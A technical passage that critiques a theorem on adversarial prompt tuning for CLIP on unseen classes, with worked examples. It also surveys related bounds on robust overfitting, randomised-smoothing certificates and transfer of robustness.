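$$s\cdot(t_H^{y}-t_H^{c})=z\cdot(t_H^{y}-t_H^{c})$$

The margin in the third assumption is therefore the correct class's lead over the other classes under the hand-crafted prompt. If that prompt misclassifies an image, the lead is zero or negative, and the image counts towards ζ. So ζ is at least the hand-crafted prompt's error on new classes.

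The theorem applies only to images that the hand-crafted prompt already classifies correctly, and it guarantees at most that the tuned prompt will also classify them correctly. It therefore cannot show that tuning improves on the hand-crafted prompt.

The limit is severe under attack. For a guarantee against every perturbation within the budget, an image has the margin only if the hand-crafted prompt keeps a lead of γ under the worst of them. PGD has already found perturbations that defeat the hand-crafted prompt on most images, which gives a minimum for ζ:

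| Encoder and attack | Hand-crafted accuracy on new classes | Smallest possible ζ |
|---|---|---|
| TeCoA for 4/255, no attack | 42.16% | 57.8% |
| TeCoA, PGD at 4/255 | 16.14% | 83.9% |
| TeCoA, PGD at 1/255 | 41.64% | 58.4% |
| Larger TeCoA, PGD at 4/255 | 40.04% | 60.0% |
| FARE, PGD at 4/255 | 20.95% | 79.1% |

In the main test, the theorem could at best guarantee that ADAPT misclassifies no more than about 84% of attacked new-class images on average. Under AutoAttack, this lowest possible bound rises to between 85% and 87% on the ten datasets other than ImageNet, depending on whether the published average contains the division error described earlier. It also varies widely between datasets, from 46% on Caltech101 to 99% on aircraft.

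On EuroSAT, the hand-crafted prompt's robust error is 77.6% and ADAPT's is 73.4%. ADAPT's error is therefore below the tightest upper bound the theorem could give, so the theorem cannot explain ADAPT's largest improvement.

A higher γ lets the prompt move further, but fewer images have a margin that large, so ζ rises. The hand-crafted prompt has the best guarantee because it has not moved and meets the condition for any positive γ.

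### Closeness without orthogonality

The second assumption also limits the leakage. Since a hand-crafted embedding has no part in U, any part that a tuned embedding has there must come from its displacement:

$$P_U\,t_t^{c}=P_U\,(t_t^{c}-t_H^{c})$$

Projecting a vector onto a subspace cannot make it longer, so ε_U is at most ε_sem. The condition therefore holds whenever γ is greater than 2(1 + B)ε_sem. In the example, this bound is 2 × 1.5 × 0.03 = 0.09, which is below 0.10. Staying close to the hand-crafted prompt is enough to meet the condition, without measuring the leakage or training a decoy.

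A more direct proof removes the leakage term altogether. Let Δ^c be the displacement of class c. The score difference under the tuned prompt is

$$z\cdot(t_t^{y}-t_t^{c})=z\cdot(t_H^{y}-t_H^{c})+z\cdot(\Delta^{y}-\Delta^{c})\ \ge\ \gamma-2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}$$

since z has length one. The condition γ > 2ε_sem is therefore sufficient, whatever the values of B and ε_U. In the example, the correct class leads by at least 0.04, twice as much as in the original proof. That proof counts the displacement into U twice, once in ε_sem and again in ε_U. With γ = 0.07 and the other values unchanged, Chen and colleagues' condition fails, because it requires more than 0.08, but the shorter condition still holds.

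A theorem in which orthogonality mattered would need a different assumption. It could assume that the tuned prompt separates the new classes by at least γ within S, without requiring it to stay close to the hand-crafted prompt. The correct class would then score highest if γ > 2Bε_U, so lower leakage would directly improve the guarantee. The theorem could also allow the tuned prompt to outperform the hand-crafted one. But it would assume that what the prompt learned about the base classes also separates the new ones, which is the main thing to explain.

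### What the training losses leave uncontrolled

Even if leakage mattered, ADAPT's orthogonal loss would not limit it in the way the theorem requires. The leakage ε_U is a maximum over individual classes, whereas the loss depends only on the average of a prompt's class embeddings, and anything that all classes share cancels out of the predictions.

In an example with two classes and three dimensions, the first two coordinates form S and the third is U. The decoy's average is (0, 0, 1), so it captures the shortcut perfectly. An image from class 1 has the embedding (0.8, 0.36, −0.48), and its shortcut points towards the wrong class.

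| Prompt | Class 1 | Class 2 | Orthogonal loss | Leakage | Lead of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
| Tuned, opposite leakage | (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | (0.64, −0.48, −0.6) | 0 | 0.6 | −0.23 |
| Tuned, shared leakage | (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | (0.64, −0.48, 0.6) | 0.47 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

With opposite leakage, the orthogonal loss is zero, yet the tuned prompt misclassifies an image that the hand-crafted prompt gets right. With shared leakage, the loss is high, but the shortcut doesn't affect the answer. The theorem also treats both prompts alike, because its proof replaces the difference between the two classes' leakages with the sum of their lengths. The semantic loss is the only one of ADAPT's losses that would discourage the harmful prompt, because it penalises distance from the hand-crafted prompt.

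The semantic loss is closer to what the theorem requires, but it covers only the base classes. A guarantee on new classes requires an ε_sem that includes the new class names. Measuring that ε_sem would require no images, since the text encoder can compute both embeddings from the class name. Chen and colleagues report no values for ε_sem, ε_U, B or γ.

The proof also does not connect the decoys to U. With two decoys, the orthogonal loss involves at most two average directions. These directions need not lie in U, and they cannot span it if U has more than two dimensions.

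The assumptions constrain U very little. For any list of class names, the first two hold with B = 1 if S is the space spanned by the hand-crafted embeddings and U is everything perpendicular to it. U then contains whatever the hand-crafted prompt does not use, including features that might help on new classes. Chen and colleagues' projection test on textures did not identify a U that fits the theorem.

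For datasets with many classes, U may not exist. ImageNet has 1,000 class names, and the embedding space has 512 dimensions. The 1,000 hand-crafted embeddings seem likely to span the whole space, in which case S would fill it and the leakage would be zero for every prompt, including APT's. If S is built from only the 500 new classes, U has at least 12 dimensions.

### What the theorem establishes

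The remaining guarantee limits how much harm tuning can do. If tuning moves each new class's embedding by at most ε_sem, the tuned prompt still correctly classifies every image that the hand-crafted prompt classifies correctly by a margin of more than 2ε_sem. This also holds for attacked images if the hand-crafted prompt's margin stays above 2ε_sem under attack.

If the correct class leads by 0.04, as in an earlier example, the guarantee holds only if each embedding moves by less than 0.02, an angle of about 1.1 degrees. This limit is very cautious because it allows for both displacements pointing in the worst possible direction. Random drift would usually change the scores far less. Replacing 2ε_sem with the length of Δ^y − Δ^c would give a less cautious limit for each pair of classes, because it would exclude movement that the two embeddings share.

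This supports the semantic loss as a remedy, provided that keeping the base-class embeddings in place also keeps the new-class embeddings in place. It does not help determine why APT fails. When APT misclassifies an image that the hand-crafted prompt classified correctly with a lead of 0.04, at least one of the two class embeddings must have moved by 0.02 or more, whether it drifted at random or moved towards a shortcut.

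### Bounds for the training classes

Other mathematical work on overfitting in adversarial training compares training images with new images from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover unseen classes. In the Caltech101 curves, robust loss on held-out images of the base classes did not get worse. Even a perfect bound of this kind could therefore hold while robustness on new classes fell sharply.

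Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, prove that a network can fit all its attacked training images and still be robust on new ones. They consider two classes and require that:

- images of different classes differ by at least twice the budget in some pixel value;
- the probability of each class changes smoothly with the image and never comes close to 50%;
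- the budget is less than a sixth of the distance between the two closest training images.

There are then infinitely many networks that minimise the adversarial training loss and whose robust error exceeds the lowest achievable one by at most

$$3J\,\big((4+2C_0)\,\varepsilon\big)^{d}\,n$$

Here n is the number of training images, d the number of pixel values, J the highest density of images compared with an even spread, and C₀ a constant that can be arbitrarily small. Geometrically, if a training image has the wrong label, the network has to memorise that label for every perturbation within the budget. These perturbed images fill a cube with sides of 2ε. An attacker can reach this cube from any image whose pixel values are all within 2ε of the training image's, and those images fill a larger cube with sides of 4ε. There is at most one larger cube for each training image. Clean errors occur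 only inside the smaller cube, so some gap between clean and robust accuracy remains.

For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 pixel values and a budget of 8/255, one cube has a volume of about 10⁻²⁷⁶⁹, so memorised labels would do almost no harm if images were spread evenly over the space of possible pixel values. But real images occupy a tiny part of that space, so J could be large enough to make the bound useless.

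Shi and colleagues construct these networks mathematically but leave open how training could find them. The network that Rice and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 ended with a robust error of 51.4%, so that training evidently did not find one. A CLIP prompt also can't implement the construction, which requires a network that can treat the surroundings of each training image separately. A text prompt can only move the boundaries between classes in a fixed embedding space.

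*Understanding Overfitting in Adversarial Training via Kernel Regression* (Zhang and Li, 2023) analyses kernel regression, a simpler model whose training can be described exactly when the perturbation budget ε is small. Kernel regression fits a smooth curve or surface to numerical labels, and very wide neural networks behave much like it. A penalty with weight λ discourages complicated functions, and the solution depends on how λ compares with ε².

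If λ is much larger than ε², adversarial training gives nearly the same function as ordinary regression. If λ is much smaller than ε², the function passes through the same training labels but becomes flat at each of them. (The paper's list of special cases swaps these two limits, but its loss implies the order given here.) A function that is flat at the training points has to be steeper in between. For example, a straight line from 0 to 1 over a unit distance has a slope of 1 everywhere, while a cubic that is flat at both ends reaches a slope of 1.5 in the middle. A new image that falls on a steep part is easier to attack.

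Zhang and Li show that, in the cases they examine, adversarial training without a regularisation penalty can have a larger error on new data than ordinary regression, and that a suitable penalty reverses this. The result helps explain why regularisation reduces robust overfitting. ADAPT's semantic loss is also a regulariser, but Zhang and Li's analysis does not cover new class names.

The length of training appears directly in a bound by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*. They use uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model can change if one training example is replaced. After T updates, the gap between the loss on training images and the expected loss on new ones is at most

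$$\frac{1}{n}+\frac{2a^2+n\,a\,b}{c\,(n-1)}\,T$$

The constants a, b and c depend on how quickly the model's output and its gradients can change, and b also grows with the perturbation budget. As the training set grows, the bound approaches abT/c, so it increases with T however many images there are. Following earlier work, the authors link the term nab to robust overfitting.

The upper bound fits the general pattern of robust overfitting, but it does not prove that longer training does harm, because the true gap can be far below it. In the version printed in *PRBench*, b does not fall to zero when the attack budget does, so the term cannot come from the attacks alone. *PRBench* also assumes that the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/T, whereas Chen and colleagues used a cosine schedule. Across the 229 trained models in *PRBench*, adversarial training had a larger gap between training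 and test performance than methods aimed at random perturbations.

The law of robustness concerns the steepness of a model that fits noisy labels. Its usual measure is the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect this law to the gap between robust loss in training and in testing, a problem that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. If v is the variance of the label noise and R the clean training loss, the gap under perturbations of length ρ is at least

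$$v-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\big)^2$$

Suppose v = 0.25, R = 0.09 and L = 1. At ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. A model that fits its training labels more closely than the noise allows must therefore do worse on new data. At ρ = 0.2, this lower bound falls to zero and gives no information.

More and colleagues then derive lower bounds on L. For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound grows as n^(1/d), the same rate as in earlier work without attacks. For only those functions with a small robust loss, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius. With 50,000 images of 3,072 pixel values each, n^(1/d) is only about 1.004, so we can conclude little about image classifiers from this rate alone. More and colleagues use squared loss and perturbations of limited total length, and leave experiments and an extension to classification losses for future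 work.

### Certificates for a single image

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the answer for one particular image. Randomised smoothing is the most practical way to obtain one for a large network. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If one class wins with probability at least p, then according to a theorem that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019, no perturbation shorter than

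$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the probability p into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.25, a class that wins 90% of the time has a certified radius of 0.32, and one that wins 80% of the time has a radius of 0.21. Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates a lower limit from the noisy copies, and the certificate holds with high confidence.

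Smoothing needs a classifier that stays accurate under noise, and prompt tuning can provide one. *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis*, a 2025 review, describes PromptSmooth, which learns text prompts that keep medical vision-language models accurate under Gaussian noise with much less computation. A better prompt raises p, which increases the certified radius.

The certificate does not depend on how the prompt was trained, so it is also valid for images from unseen classes. But it has to be computed for each image, and a certificate for one image does not guarantee that others of the same class will have a useful radius. If tuning on base classes made a prompt worse on new ones, images from the new classes would have smaller radii or incorrect answers. A certificate guarantees only that the answer will not change, even if that answer is wrong.

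New class names also create a practical problem, because each list of names defines a different classifier to certify. *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* (2023) studies how to certify these classifiers more quickly when users write their own prompts as they use the model. If the prompts are text-only, the image embeddings of the noisy copies do not depend on them, so a user can store the embeddings and test new names without running the image encoder again.

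Researchers have also extended smoothing to models that write text. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, group the possible outputs, for example into harmful and harmless ones, and certify the group. Their theory tolerates a limited rate of grouping errors. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images, and certifies the most common answer. In both papers, each certificate covers a single input.

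These certificates also differ from the tests in earlier sections because they limit the total length of a perturbation rather than the change to each pixel value. CLIP's standard input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. Changing every value by one brightness level (1/255) gives a perturbation of length 1.52, and changing every value by 4/255 gives a length of 6.09. If all values change by the same amount, a certified radius of 0.32 guarantees protection only up to about a fifth of a brightness level per value.

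With σ = 0.25, a certificate for the full 1/255 budget would require the winning class to lose on no more than about six noisy copies in ten billion. Even if 100,000 copies all gave the same answer, the certified radius at 99.9% confidence would be only 0.95. More noise would increase the radius for a given p but also make the image harder to recognise. Smoothing therefore offers real proofs, but for much smaller perturbations than those in the base-to-new test.

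### Robustness that carries over to new tasks

The closest result to a guarantee for unseen classes concerns linear classifiers that use the output of a pretrained network, not prompts. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves that the robustness of the network's output constrains the robustness of the classifier, regardless of how the network was pretrained. It gives a bound on the loss that does not depend on the new task, and a criterion for robust classification. This kind of result is relevant to new class names because CLIP with a fixed list of prompts is a linear classifier on the image embedding.

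A simple argument, which is not taken from their paper, shows how such a guarantee works. Suppose that no attack within the budget can move an image's embedding by more than r. The attack can then change the score difference between classes y and c by at most r times the distance between their text embeddings. The answer stays correct if

$$z\cdot(t^{y}-t^{c})>r\,\|t^{y}-t^{c}\|_2$$

for every wrong class c. If two text embeddings have a cosine of 0.8, they are 0.63 apart. A lead of 0.04 then survives as long as the attack moves the image embedding by less than 0.063. Spreading the text embeddings further apart makes the model more confident but gives no extra protection, because both sides of the inequality grow together.

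Because the image encoder is frozen, r, the bound on how far an attack can move the image embedding, is the same for every class name and for the hand-crafted prompt, APT and ADAPT. A robust encoder limits this movement equally for every class, but an attack may still change the prediction if the prompt gives the correct class too small a lead over the others.

This can be combined with the useful part of Chen and colleagues' theorem. If the hand-crafted prompt gives the correct class a lead of m on the clean image, the tuned prompt resists every attack within the budget when

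$$m-2\varepsilon_{\text{sem}}>r\,\|t_t^{y}-t_t^{c}\|_2$$

With m = 0.10, ε_sem = 0.03, r = 0.05 and text embeddings 0.63 apart, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is about 0.03, so the image is safe. Everything except r can be computed from clean images and class names.

The guarantee needs r to be an upper limit on how far an embedding can move, and tight upper limits are hard to compute for deep networks. An attack such as PGD shows only that the embedding can move at least a certain distance. Even with an exact r, most images would have no guarantee at the larger budget. With the TeCoA encoder, attacks at 4/255 cause errors on about 62% of the new-class images that the hand-crafted prompt classifies correctly without an attack, so a guarantee for that prompt could cover at most the other 38%.
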